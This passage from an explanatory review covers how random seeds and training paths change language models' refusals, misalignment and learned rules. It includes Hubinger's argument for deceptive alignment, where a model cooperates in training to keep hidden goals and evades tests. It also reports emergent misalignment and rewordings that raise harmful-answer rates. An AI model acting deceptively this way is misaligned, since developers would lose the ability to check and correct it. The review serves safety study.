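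The finding that the recipe has little effect on refusal profiles therefore concerns pretraining data. Developers can change a profile substantially through safety training. But if they repeat the pretraining and keep the safety training the same, the profile will also change, in a way they did not choose.

### One number behind half of the difference

Chang and colleagues also looked inside the models for the source of these differences. Earlier research had found that a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests differ along a particular direction, and that refusals depend on this direction. Models from the same pretraining run had almost the same refusal direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, while the directions in models from separate runs were nearly perpendicular, with an average of −0.02.

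This let the researchers test McCann's suggestion that a rotation can carry a direction from one run to another. They erased a direction from each of twelve models and measured how much more often the model complied with plainly worded harmful requests. Erasing a direction taken from a model from another pretraining run had practically no effect. When they first applied a rotation that aligned the two models' signals, erasing the rotated direction had on average 90% of the effect of erasing the model's own direction, and it met the criterion they had set in advance in 11 of the 12 models. This result supports McCann's account, though for some of the models the rotation worked only because the fit included the fixed formatting tokens that surround every request.

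The directions therefore have similar effects, but the models can still place a given prompt at different points along them. To measure how much this matters, the researchers took each prompt's position along one model's refusal direction, relative to that model's other prompts, and imposed the same relative position on a model from another run. This closed 49% of the gap between the correlation of refusal profiles across separate runs and the correlation within one run. Assigning the positions to the wrong prompts made the profiles less similar. About half of the run-specific part of a refusal profile therefore depends on the prompt's position along this one direction, at least in these twelve models trained with one recipe.

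Differences late in pretraining can also affect refusal. Chang and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues in which branches of a single pretraining run differed only in their last 1% of tokens, yet refused differently after identical post-training.

### Five fine-tunings of the same model

Many developers fine-tune a model released by another company instead of pretraining their own. Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens a model's refusals. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how much this effect depends on the seed. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two ordinary datasets of instructions and answers from which earlier researchers had removed everything related to safety. They used five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and tested the model after each of five passes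 through the data. The harmfulness score was the share of 440 unsafe instructions that the model fulfilled.

Fine-tuning raised the average score substantially for every combination of model and data, so the increase does not depend on a lucky seed, although its size varied. In the most extreme case, the scores of five Llama models after four passes ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Some of that range comes from sampling only one answer to each of the 440 instructions. With a true score of 0.78, this sampling gives a standard deviation of at most 2 points, and five such measurements would span 4.6 points on average. The observed range of 9 points was twice as wide, but it was the widest among many conditions, so it overstates the usual effect of a seed.

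Fraser and colleagues show how such variation can mislead a researcher who trains only one model per condition. Llama models had higher average scores when the software chose words at random than when it always chose the most probable word. But the ranges of the five seeds overlapped so much that a comparison based on one seed could have given the opposite result.

The content of the fine-tuning data affected average harmfulness more than the seed did. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the same questions, harmfulness rose far less than with answers written by people. The study reports only average scores, so it does not show whether models with equal scores fulfilled the same instructions.

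### Random answers from a single model

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much random word choice affects refusals in four released models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered 876 harmful requests 20 times, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. A sampling seed fixes the random word choices and is unrelated to training. The temperature controls how random the choices are, and at zero the software always picks the most probable word. A judge labelled each answer as refusal, partial help or full help.

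Between 18% and 28% of the requests, depending on the model, received more than one label. The share rose with temperature, from an average of 7.8% at zero to 19.4% at 1.0. It should be zero at temperature zero, but rounding noise changed some answers, and the judge sometimes gave different labels to identical text. For one model, judge errors alone accounted for at least 9 of the 81 requests with mixed labels at temperature zero.

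These percentages make refusals look less stable than they are. A model that complies with a request at a steady rate of 5% has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of complying at least once in 20 answers. The percentages also depend on how partial help is labeled. When Larsen counted it as refusal, the average share of requests with mixed labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. For the Llama model, a single answer agreed with the majority of all 20 answers 92.5% of the time.

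Chang and colleagues' data contain 20 answers to each of thousands of prompts. With that many answers, sampling contributed a standard deviation of only 0.15 points to a model's average compliance rate, while the pretraining run contributed 2.7 points and the post-training seed 2.1.

Measuring a model's profile takes more answers than measuring its average. With 20 answers per prompt, sampling added about 40% as much variance to a profile as the pretraining run did. With one answer per prompt, the sampling variance would be 20 times larger, or about eight times the variance from the run. A tester who compared two models by single answers would therefore see many disagreements, mostly because of sampling rather than differences between the models.

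### Emergent misalignment and the missing seeds

A refusal test measures whether a model helps with a harmful request. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on narrow, flawed data misbehaves on ordinary requests. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. Betley and colleagues usually measured misalignment as the share of answers to a few open-ended questions that a judge considered misaligned, and most later studies adopted this measure.

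If the same fine-tuning produced misaligned models with some seeds and harmless ones with others, a single test would be weak evidence of how dangerous the data is. Later studies have mostly addressed other questions. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets, but used only one seed for each of the 104 combinations. They warn that their error bars leave out the variation between training runs. Their results therefore cannot show whether a second fine-tuning would produce a similar rate of misalignment.

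The usual test is also too small to detect moderate differences between seeds. If a model's true rate of misaligned answers is 20%, the rate measured from ten answers to each of eight questions has a standard deviation of up to 4.5 percentage points. The choice of questions adds to the uncertainty. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned a model on reckless advice about extreme sports. It gave misaligned answers 27% of the time on one set of 168 prompts and 42% of the time on another set of nine. Researchers can compare two seeds only if they use the same questions and judge for both.

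### A search for better-aligned runs

A model can often fit its training data in more than one way, so some runs might learn the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues searched for such runs in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (June 2026). They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice using several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised the learning rate to push the weights towards different solutions.

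The researchers then looked for pairs of runs in which the better-aligned run also had the lower training loss, and recorded the largest difference in alignment score. A large difference would mean that one run had learned the narrow data at least as well with less damage elsewhere. The differences were small and shrank as the researchers used more test questions, which suggests that much of the variation was measurement noise. In most of their experiments with different models and data, misalignment increased as the training loss fell.

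This is evidence that the average level of misalignment depends mainly on how well a model has learned the narrow data. However, the search varied the schedule but not the seed, and every run started from the same weights, so it could have missed a rare benign solution. It also gives no information about models from another pretraining run.

Zhang and colleagues also found that misalignment varied across questions. In one comparison, harmlessness scores for individual questions ranged from 73 to 99 out of 100. Part of this pattern existed before fine-tuning. On two large sets of questions, the fine-tuned models' scores had an average correlation of about 0.3 with the original pretrained model's scores. The models' internal signals for a question, recorded before fine-tuning, predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in later scores. If this part of the pattern comes from pretraining, separate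 pretraining runs may well become misaligned on different questions, just as they refuse different prompts, but no one has tested this.

### The same attention heads after different fine-tunings

Models that become misaligned through different data may still use the same components to produce bad answers. In October 2026, Haseeb and Tahir tested this with three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on advice about extreme sports. For each copy, they found the direction that separated the activations of misaligned answers from those of aligned ones. They then transferred the output of one attention head at a time from the copy into the original model and ranked the heads by how far this moved the activations in that direction.

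Three of the 368 candidate heads were among the top five in all three copies. If the top-five lists were random, the expected number of shared heads would be about 0.001. Replacing the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 39% to 23% for the medical copy, from 51% to 13% for the financial copy and from 42% to 11% for the sports copy. Replacing the outputs of random heads in the same layers changed the rates much less. The rates come from nine prompts with 16 answers each.

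The three copies began with identical weights, so they had the same set of heads from the start, like the models of Chang and colleagues that shared a pretraining run. Fine-tuning left those weights frozen and added small adjustments to them. The shared heads are therefore consistent with the finding of Bali and colleagues that many heads have no close match in another pretraining run. The result suggests that fine-tuning on different harmful data can use the same existing components of one model. A developer could not assume that heads in the same positions would matter in a model pretrained again from scratch.

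### Equal rates with different kinds of misbehavior

In November 2026, Domingues and colleagues replaced the single misalignment rate with a profile of eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination, flattery of the user and help with dangerous activities. They used 3,202 test items and left out those on the subject of the fine-tuning data, so that a model trained on bad medical advice did not count as broadly misaligned for giving more of it. For each behavior, they calculated

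(r′ − r) / (1 − r),

where r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it. The result is the share of the possible increase that occurred. A rise from 60% to 80%, for example, gives 0.5.

The rate on the usual eight questions captured the overall amount of change fairly well. Across the 104 fine-tuned models, its rank correlation with the average of the eight behaviors was 0.84. But 1,317 pairs of models had the same rate on the eight questions, and in 68% of those pairs at least one behavior differed by more than 0.2. The largest difference within a pair was typically 0.28, four times what repeated sampling of the test items would produce for a single model.

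Many of those equal rates were probably zero, since so many exact matches would otherwise be unlikely. Models that scored zero on the eight questions could still have changed in other ways. Those fine-tuned on flawed mathematics averaged 0.00 on these questions but 0.31 for deception. Deception accounted for most of the large hidden differences. But its rates were already between 46% and 70% before fine-tuning, so a score of 0.31 corresponds to a rise of only about 9 to 17 percentage points. At the highest misalignment rates, the profiles became more alike, perhaps because models that misbehave in most ways have less room to differ.

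These models differed in data and architecture, so the hidden differences between them do not show what effect the seed has, but they do matter for how to measure that effect. If ten fine-tuning runs with different seeds all scored zero on the eight questions, a developer could wrongly conclude that the seed does not matter, even if some of the models had become more deceptive than others.

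## Whether a model's rules and goals depend on the course of its training

A test can distinguish two models only if it includes items they would answer differently, so adding more items on which they agree does not help. Suppose two models follow different rules that give the same answer on 99% of ordinary inputs. Their accuracy on a test of ordinary inputs can differ by at most one percentage point, but on a test of only the remaining 1%, one could score 100% and the other 0%.

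### Equal scores and different rules

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one pretrained BERT model 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. On new examples of the same kind, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same label to an average of 93.1% of the examples.

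A model can do well on such examples by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence built from the same words. This shortcut fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The models' accuracy on sentences with subject and object swapped in this way ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points, so the relative variance R is about 0.8. Guessing would have given 50%, so most of the models were relying heavily on the shortcut.

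All the models failed on some other sentences. Hardly any recognized that "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "The senators helped the managers", and the best model scored 4% on sentences of this type. A developer could have discovered that weakness from a single run. McCoy and colleagues suspect that runs differ because the loss has many equally good minima, and which one a run reaches depends on chance. They expected even more variation if the pretraining were repeated too.

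D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on data like the training data. They contrast this with failures that the data itself causes, such as a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks predicted cancer in the training data, so any accurate model would have used them. In an underspecified problem, a model could do just as well without the shortcut, and some runs may avoid it.

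They trained a standard image classifier with 50 different seeds. Its accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. R was thus about 0.000002 on the ordinary photographs and 0.015 on the pixelated ones. Accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted which models would be most accurate on pixelated ones, so picking the seed with the best standard score would not have helped. Underspecification may also explain why Jordan's classifiers differed much more on sketches than on photographs.

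The same thing happened in models meant for practical use. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten classifiers to detect eye disease in images of the retina. The classifiers varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Two of them gave probabilities that were similarly reliable for each of the four familiar cameras but clearly differed in reliability for the new one. D'Amour and colleagues also pretrained BERT five times, fine-tuned each pretrained model 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are, and measured how closely each resulting model's associations between gender and occupation followed employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although all 100 models judged sentence similarity about equally well.

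### When a run settles on a rule

If runs end up with different rules, a developer would like to know how early the difference appears. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, approached this by blending the weights of two trained models:

θ = α θ_A + (1 − α) θ_B

As α goes from 0 to 1, the blend changes from model B into model A. The researchers blended pairs of McCoy's models in this way. The blends kept a low loss when the two models behaved alike on the word-order test, but when they behaved differently, the loss on ordinary examples rose between them. Models that behaved differently therefore lay in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. Models in the larger basin tended to rely on grammatical phrases, and those in the smaller one on unordered sets of words.

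Juneja and colleagues then followed fine-tuning runs on a second task, recognizing paraphrases. As training continued, some models near the border between two clusters drifted into the cluster that handled unfamiliar sentences better, while models near the center of a cluster moved further into it. An early check could therefore predict the final rule for the central models but not for those near the border. Behavior also changed gradually with distance from the border, so neither cluster was perfectly uniform.

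In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found runs that never settled on one rule. They used the question task that Zhao and colleagues later adopted, in which the English rule and a simpler one both fit the training questions. They trained 50 seeds on each data mixture and tested each model every 2,000 steps on questions that distinguish the two rules. They measured instability as the average absolute change in accuracy between consecutive tests, so a run that alternates between 20% and 80% has an instability of 0.6, and one that stays at 100% has 0.

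Every stable run on these mixtures ended at either 0% or 100%, meaning it had adopted one rule completely. The unstable runs swung between the rules, and many ended somewhere in between. Their loss and their accuracy on familiar questions stayed steady, so the usual training curves did not show the swings.

The training data determined how often each outcome occurred. When the data had no sentences with a clause in the middle, such as "The dog that can bark will run", all 50 seeds failed to learn the English rule. When such sentences made up all the extra examples, the result depended on how many different grammatical structures they had. With fewer than 5 structures, the models memorized them and did not learn a general rule. With 5 to 20, training was unstable. With at least 50, runs reliably adopted the English rule. Disagreement between seeds therefore depends partly on the data, and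 a developer may be able to reduce it by changing the data rather than training more models.

### Path dependence

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a 2022 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, uses the term path dependence for how strongly a model's final behavior depends on the way its training happened to go. The post divides it into eight questions:

- **Variance across runs.** How much do models with different seeds differ?
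- **Sensitivity to the set-up.** How much does a small change in the training method matter?
- **Distinct clusters.** Do the final models fall into a few types or along a continuous range?
- **Stability of clusters.** Does a run stay in the cluster that it enters early?
- **Predictive power of mid-training checks.** Can a researcher pause a run halfway and tell how the model will turn out?
- **Sensitivity to early interventions.** Does a little extra training at an early stage change the final model?
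- **Survival of circuits.** Do circuits from early training remain at the end?
- **A closed form.** Can a researcher tell which of two final networks is more likely from fixed properties such as their complexity, without following the order in which a network learns things? If so, path dependence is low.

The post assumes, without proof, that the answers tend to go together. They did not in Qin's runs, where the final models varied greatly between seeds but a mid-training check would have been useless for the unstable ones.

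The post also proposes three mechanisms that could make path dependence high. First, there may be several self-consistent ways to represent the world, each stable once training reaches it. Second, a feature that appears early may remove the training signal for a better one, because a crude rule that gets nearly every example right leaves few errors to learn from. Third, some features may have several parts that are useful only together, so whether training finds them depends on what the network has already learned.

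Path dependence would be low if late changes wiped out early circuits, if only one solution worked well enough, or if paths of low loss connected solutions that look very different. One example of a late change is grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and much later switches to a general algorithm.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe a mathematical reason for such late changes. It comes from Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights in light of the data. Let U be a simple solution and V a more complex one that fits better. If ℓ is a solution's average loss and λ a measure of its complexity, then after n examples

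log(P(U)/P(V)) ≈ (λ_V − λ_U) log n − n(ℓ_U − ℓ_V).

The advantage of simplicity grows only with log n, while the advantage of a better fit grows with n. If the complexities differ by 10 and the losses by 0.001, U is more probable until about 117,000 examples, and V after that. A check after 50,000 examples would therefore find U, even though V becomes more probable later. If both solutions fit the training data equally well, the fit term is zero and the simpler one stays ahead, even if it is not what the developer intended. Real training is not exact Bayesian inference, so this is a possible mechanism rather than a prediction.

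### Goals that persist from earlier training

The order of training can also affect what an agent pursues. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small networks to reach an object of a particular color and shape in a maze. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from numerical rewards for its actions rather than from examples of correct answers. Of the 108 agents in their main analysis, 12 learned to reach one object, and 96 learned to reach one object and then learned to reach another. The researchers then gave each agent a choice between the two objects in each of 276 pairs.

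The agents had fairly consistent preferences, even for objects they had never encountered in training. In 90% of new pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which object an agent chose more often. Agents were still attracted to features of the first goal after training on the second. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more than they would have otherwise, and valued the second goal's new feature much less. This fits the proposal that features learned early weaken the training signal for later ones.

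Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Each stage of training raises the value of the current goal to a fixed target. In a simplified version, all features start at 0, the target is 1, and any increase is split equally between color and shape. Training on a red cross gives red and cross 0.5 each. A red ring then already has a value of 0.5, so training on it adds only 0.25 to red and 0.25 to ring. The final values are 0.75 for red, 0.5 for cross and 0.25 for ring. Training in the opposite order swaps the values of cross and ring. If the two goals share no feature, all four features end at 0.5 in either order.

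Brown and Young conclude that the agents' values are path dependent. But a version of their model that ignored the order of the stages predicted preferences almost as well, so order explained only a small part of the variation. They also trained each sequence with a single seed, so their results concern the effect of a planned sequence of tasks and do not show how much goals differ by chance between runs of the same sequence.

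### Stages that every run goes through

Other evidence points towards low path dependence. One reply to the 2022 post notes that language models of many sizes form induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated sequence, at about the same point in training. Aoyama and colleagues also found this across their three seeds. The reply adds that the timing is very sensitive to how the network encodes the positions of words, which is a design choice that does not depend on the seed.

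*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. All the models went through similar phases during training, as their predictions came to follow the statistics of longer and longer word sequences. A word's frequency, the frequency of short sequences, and the word's similarity in meaning to its context explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' predictions for individual words. In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), four runs of a small model with different random seeds also developed very similar large-scale structure but differed in detail.

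A stage of training can occur in every run but vary in strength. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a period when models do worse than chance on sentences with a repeated name. This period appeared in all nine of the 160-million-parameter PolyPythias runs tested, but the lowest accuracy in each run ranged from 14.7% to 36.3%.

These studies mostly measure how models predict ordinary text, where the training data tightly constrains the predictions. Models could still differ greatly on sentences that the data does not cover, as in McCoy's experiment. Another reply to the 2022 post suggests that path dependence is low for loss but moderate to high for specific behaviors and internal representations.

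### Two routes to deceptive alignment

Deceptive alignment is a hypothetical case in which a model behaves well in training as a strategy to preserve goals that its developers do not want. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (August 2022), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued that deceptive alignment is likely whether path dependence is high or low. He assumed that training is so demanding that a successful model must fully understand what its developers want. Such a model could have the intended goal itself, the goal of finding out what the developers want and doing it, or some other long-term goal, in which case it would cooperate only as a strategy.

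If path dependence is high, the order of learning matters:

1. Early in training, the model acquires rough goals that usually earn a high score. An agent might head for the right side of the screen because the coin has always been there.
2. Training improves these goals and the model's knowledge of the world together. The model probably learns how its own training works before its goals are exactly right.
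3. It then knows more about what the developers want than its goals reflect. Correcting the goals would take many small steps. Making them long-term takes one short step, after which the model can work out that it should cooperate for now.
4. Its performance is then as good as its knowledge allows, so training has no further reason to change the goals.

If path dependence is low, only the properties of the finished model matter. All three kinds of model need the same knowledge and planning ability, so they differ mainly in how much information it takes to specify their goals. The intended goal is complicated, but almost any simple long-term goal is enough for a deceptive model. However, deceptive models need extra computation to work out that they should cooperate. Hubinger thinks that a preference for fast computation could therefore make deceptive models less likely, but that developers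 would be reluctant to impose one because it makes models worse at new tasks.

Neither route requires runs to differ. The first requires only that the outcome depend on the order in which a model learns things. If the model learns about its training before perfecting its goals in nearly every run, as Hubinger expects, then nearly every run produces a deceptive model. If the order varied by chance, some runs would produce a model with the intended goal.

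On the second route, every run gives the same result if training always finds the simplest solution. But Hubinger cites Mingard and colleagues' finding that the chance of reaching a particular network through training was close to the chance of drawing it at random from all networks that perform well. Random draws can give different results each time, even though they do not depend on a path. If deceptive solutions have an advantage of b bits, they are 2^b times as probable as the others. With 10 bits, about one run in a thousand would produce a non-deceptive solution, and with one bit, one in three would. Hubinger considers it unclear whether the real figure is nearer 10 bits or 10,000.

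In a comment on the post, Robert Kirk objected to both routes. Making a goal long-term may not be a small change, because the model must first be able to plan that far ahead. The model's knowledge may also never get ahead of its goals, if it learns what the developers want only as fast as it uses that knowledge to guide its actions. As for simplicity, a deceptive model also has to represent what the developers want to imitate it. An aligned model could use the same representation as its goal, which might take no more information than a separate goal would.

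Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence and thought that version of the argument was more robust because it doesn't require tracing a complicated sequence of events. Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, likewise notes that arguments about the path training takes may be irrelevant if training in effect directly compares the kinds of model it could end with.

### Different answers for different training processes

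In the discussion of the 2022 post, one researcher argued that path dependence probably varies between training processes, and that developers could treat it as a design choice. Another described a small network trained with a penalty on large weights for about the first 100 steps. It reached a different solution than it did when trained without the penalty, and the difference lasted for at least 5,000 steps.

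Two participants disagreed about whether "path dependence" covers a case where practically every random start leads to the same result, but a simple deliberate change early in training leads to another. One said it does, because developers can steer the result. The other said it doesn't, because the path would make no difference in ordinary training. In practice, such a case would mean that consistent results across runs don't rule out changing the result by intervening early.

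Another reply is that reinforcement learning will probably be the main source of path dependence that matters for safety. In reinforcement learning, a model's actions affect which situations it encounters and therefore what it learns next, whereas in ordinary pretraining its predictions don't affect which text it is trained on.

A standard example from probability theory shows what such feedback can do. An urn contains one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats this many times. In every trial the share of red balls approaches a fixed value, but that value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Its relative variance R is 1/3, however many balls the urn eventually holds. Early draws still help predict the final share. If 70 of the first 100 balls are red, it will very probably lie between 61% and 79%. The urn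 favors neither color, whereas real rewards favor better actions, so the comparison fits best where two strategies earn about the same reward.

### What an early check or another run can reveal

The 2022 post separates two ways to predict a final model, using either an earlier stage of the same run or a different run. It leaves open whether one tends to work where the other fails. The experiments include cases where both work, where neither works, where only the first works, and where only the second works.

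| | Different runs end alike | Different runs end differently |
|---|---|---|
| **An early check predicts the result** | Question models with varied examples that favor one rule | Paraphrase models near the center of a cluster |
| **An early check misleads** | Models that pass through the dip on repeated names | Question models that swing between two rules |

If goals vary between runs but settle early, developers can inspect each model partway through training and correct or abandon it. Hubinger sees an advantage in acting before a model knows enough to hide its goals. Training against deception after it has appeared might only teach the model to conceal it better. However, developers would have to inspect every run separately, and a second laboratory that copied the method with small changes could get a different result.

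If all runs end alike, one finished model is evidence about the next. Suppose a developer thinks a training method has a 50% chance of producing a safe model, and the first model turns out to be safe. The second model's chance of being safe rises to 100% if all runs have the same outcome, and stays at 50% if the outcomes are independent. But checking and correcting a model early in training may do little good if later training replaces the rules and goals that the developer checked. The developer then needs a reliable test of the finished model, and a deceptive model would try to pass any test it recognized.

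Repeated training runs can also agree on the wrong rule. When Qin and colleagues used data that favored the simpler of two rules, more varied examples again made training more stable, but the models settled on the simpler rule, which gives the wrong answer to every question where the two rules differ.

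## Why rare behaviors escape prediction from averages

Two learned rules may disagree on only a tiny share of a model's inputs. The tail of a distribution is its rare, extreme part, and safety work has to deal with two tails. The tail of inputs contains the few unusual prompts on which an otherwise well-behaved model fails, and the tail of runs contains the few training runs that turn out badly in a set-up that usually works. A larger test set can reveal more of one model's rare failures, but it gives no information about runs that nobody has made. Extra training runs can reveal more of the bad runs, but if every run is tested on the same thousand prompts, failures on other prompts stay hidden.

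### A behavior too rare to move the loss

Suppose a model goes wrong on one token in a million and adds 10 units to the loss each time. This is a severe error, since it makes the correct token about 22,000 times less probable. Yet the average loss rises by only

10 / 1,000,000 = 0.00001.

The losses of Chang and colleagues' one-billion-parameter models had a standard deviation of 0.0125 between pretraining runs. That is 1,250 times the effect of a fault that changes the average loss by 0.00001. A researcher comparing average losses would need about 12.5 million runs with the fault and as many without it before the difference reached two standard errors.

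The averaging that steadies the loss also makes it insensitive to rare behaviors. Brout's argument requires that each block contribute little to the total, which means the total carries almost no information about any single block.

Counting failures directly avoids this dilution, but counts of rare events are noisy. If failures occur independently and m is the expected number, the count has a variance of about m, so its relative variance R is m/m², or 1/m. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that is likely to comply with a forbidden request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts contains 0.01 such prompts on average, so R is 100 and the tester has a 99% chance of seeing none. Ten billion prompts in deployment contain about a hundred, so R is 0.01 and the number of failures is fairly certain, even though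 it was almost impossible to measure beforehand.

If the failure rate also differs between runs, with relative variance V, then R for the count is 1/m + V. A larger deployment shrinks only the 1/m term.

Sometimes a developer cares less about the number of failures than about the worst one. The largest of n values is not a sum, so Brout's argument does not apply to it. Suppose each prompt has a risk score, and the share of prompts that score above s is e^(−s). The highest score among n prompts then averages about ln n + 0.58. That is 7.5 for a test of a thousand prompts and 21.3 for a deployment of a billion, nearly three times as high, although both sets of prompts come from the same distribution. The standard deviation of the highest score stays at about 1.3 as n grows, so R falls only as 1/(log n)².

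Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that an input too rare to appear in training can become common afterwards, especially if an attacker searches for it. For example, a jailbreak that appears in one in a billion ordinary prompts is no longer rare once someone posts it online.

Even innocent changes to a request's wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models under test. For one request, the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 gives a harmful answer rose from five in a trillion with the original wording to 0.15% with the rewording that raised it most. For another, it rose from about one in a million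 to 19%.

Angell and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 313 harmful requests. When the software always picked the most probable word, each model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it drew 10,000 random answers to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

### Failures that few runs have

Rare runs can matter as much as rare inputs. In Reents and Urbanczik's random walk, a rare first step made the average diverge although almost every run agreed. A developer with a few good runs has little evidence against such exceptions. If a fraction f of all runs have a fault, then k independent runs all avoid it with probability (1 − f)^k. The largest f that remains compatible with k faultless runs, at 95% confidence, is

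f = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

| Runs, all without the fault | Share of runs that could still have it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Developers can usually afford only one run at the largest size, and one run rules out almost nothing. The table also assumes that the developer would notice the fault. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) studies classifiers that learn to resist deliberately altered images and then suddenly lose that resistance. In one failed run, the classifier still resisted attacks on the images set aside for monitoring, while its resistance on the test images collapsed. Even adding measurements to the training program altered the sequence of random numbers and changed which seeds failed.

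Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, measured failure rates on a larger scale. They fine-tuned nine language models to detect false answers, using four amounts of training data and 59 runs of each combination, for a total of 2,124 runs. Fifty-nine is the smallest number of runs without a failure that brings f below 5%. If one of the 59 fails, the limit rises to about 8%, and the developer must reach 93 runs without a second failure to bring it back to 5%.

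In one of Choi and colleagues' set-ups, most runs scored about 0.97 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. About one run in five fell below the required level, and several were close to guessing, but the mean was still above the required level. Averaging over more runs would have made this mean more precise, but the mean would still not have shown how often a run fails. Choi and colleagues also examined the documentation of 300 published fine-tuned models. None of it included how often training failed, and only three models had results from more than one run.

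Such failures may also occur in larger models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs of fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Two runs scored about 76 and the third scored 68.7. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, but with only three runs, its 95% confidence interval is 2.3 to 27.7. The paper interprets the low score as an occasional failure rather than ordinary scatter, but three runs are too few to establish this.

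### Extrapolating from the worst test results

Since developers cannot test billions of prompts, some researchers try to predict the worst cases from milder ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from a prompt's elicitation probability, the probability p that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. A prompt that has so far produced only refusals may still have a p of one in a million, so even a test with no failures can show how close the model came to failing.

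Their forecast has four steps:

1. Measure p for each test prompt and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and estimate, for each, the fraction S of all prompts that would score higher.
3. Fit a straight line to these ten points, log S = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of prompts in deployment, and convert the score back into a probability.

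The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form, for which log S becomes nearly linear at high scores.

Suppose the fitted line gives a p of 10^−6 for the worst prompt in a hundred and 10^−4 for the worst in a thousand. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and because the line is straight, it falls by another third with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast is therefore 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000, 1.7% for the worst in 100,000 and 6.5% for the worst in a million.

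Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using prompts that ask for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence for each substance. The forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. But 72% of them were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a bell curve fitted to all the scores were worse, missing by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average and falling too low 72% of the time.

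The straight line had a larger advantage over the bell curve in predicting how often p exceeds a given threshold. It missed by about 0.8 orders of magnitude, while the bell curve missed by 3 to 4. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers and searched them for keywords. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

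These experiments left out two difficulties of real deployment. The test and deployment prompts always came from the same distribution, and the deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests. Forecasting from a thousand prompts to a billion would require extending the line twice as far on its logarithmic scale.

Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentences with estimates for harmful answers of any wording. Their method is importance sampling, which draws from a distribution where the rare event is common and then corrects for the change. They added a steering vector to the model to make it less safe, drew answers x from this altered model, and averaged

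(probability of x in the original model / probability of x in the altered model) × (1 if x is harmful, otherwise 0).

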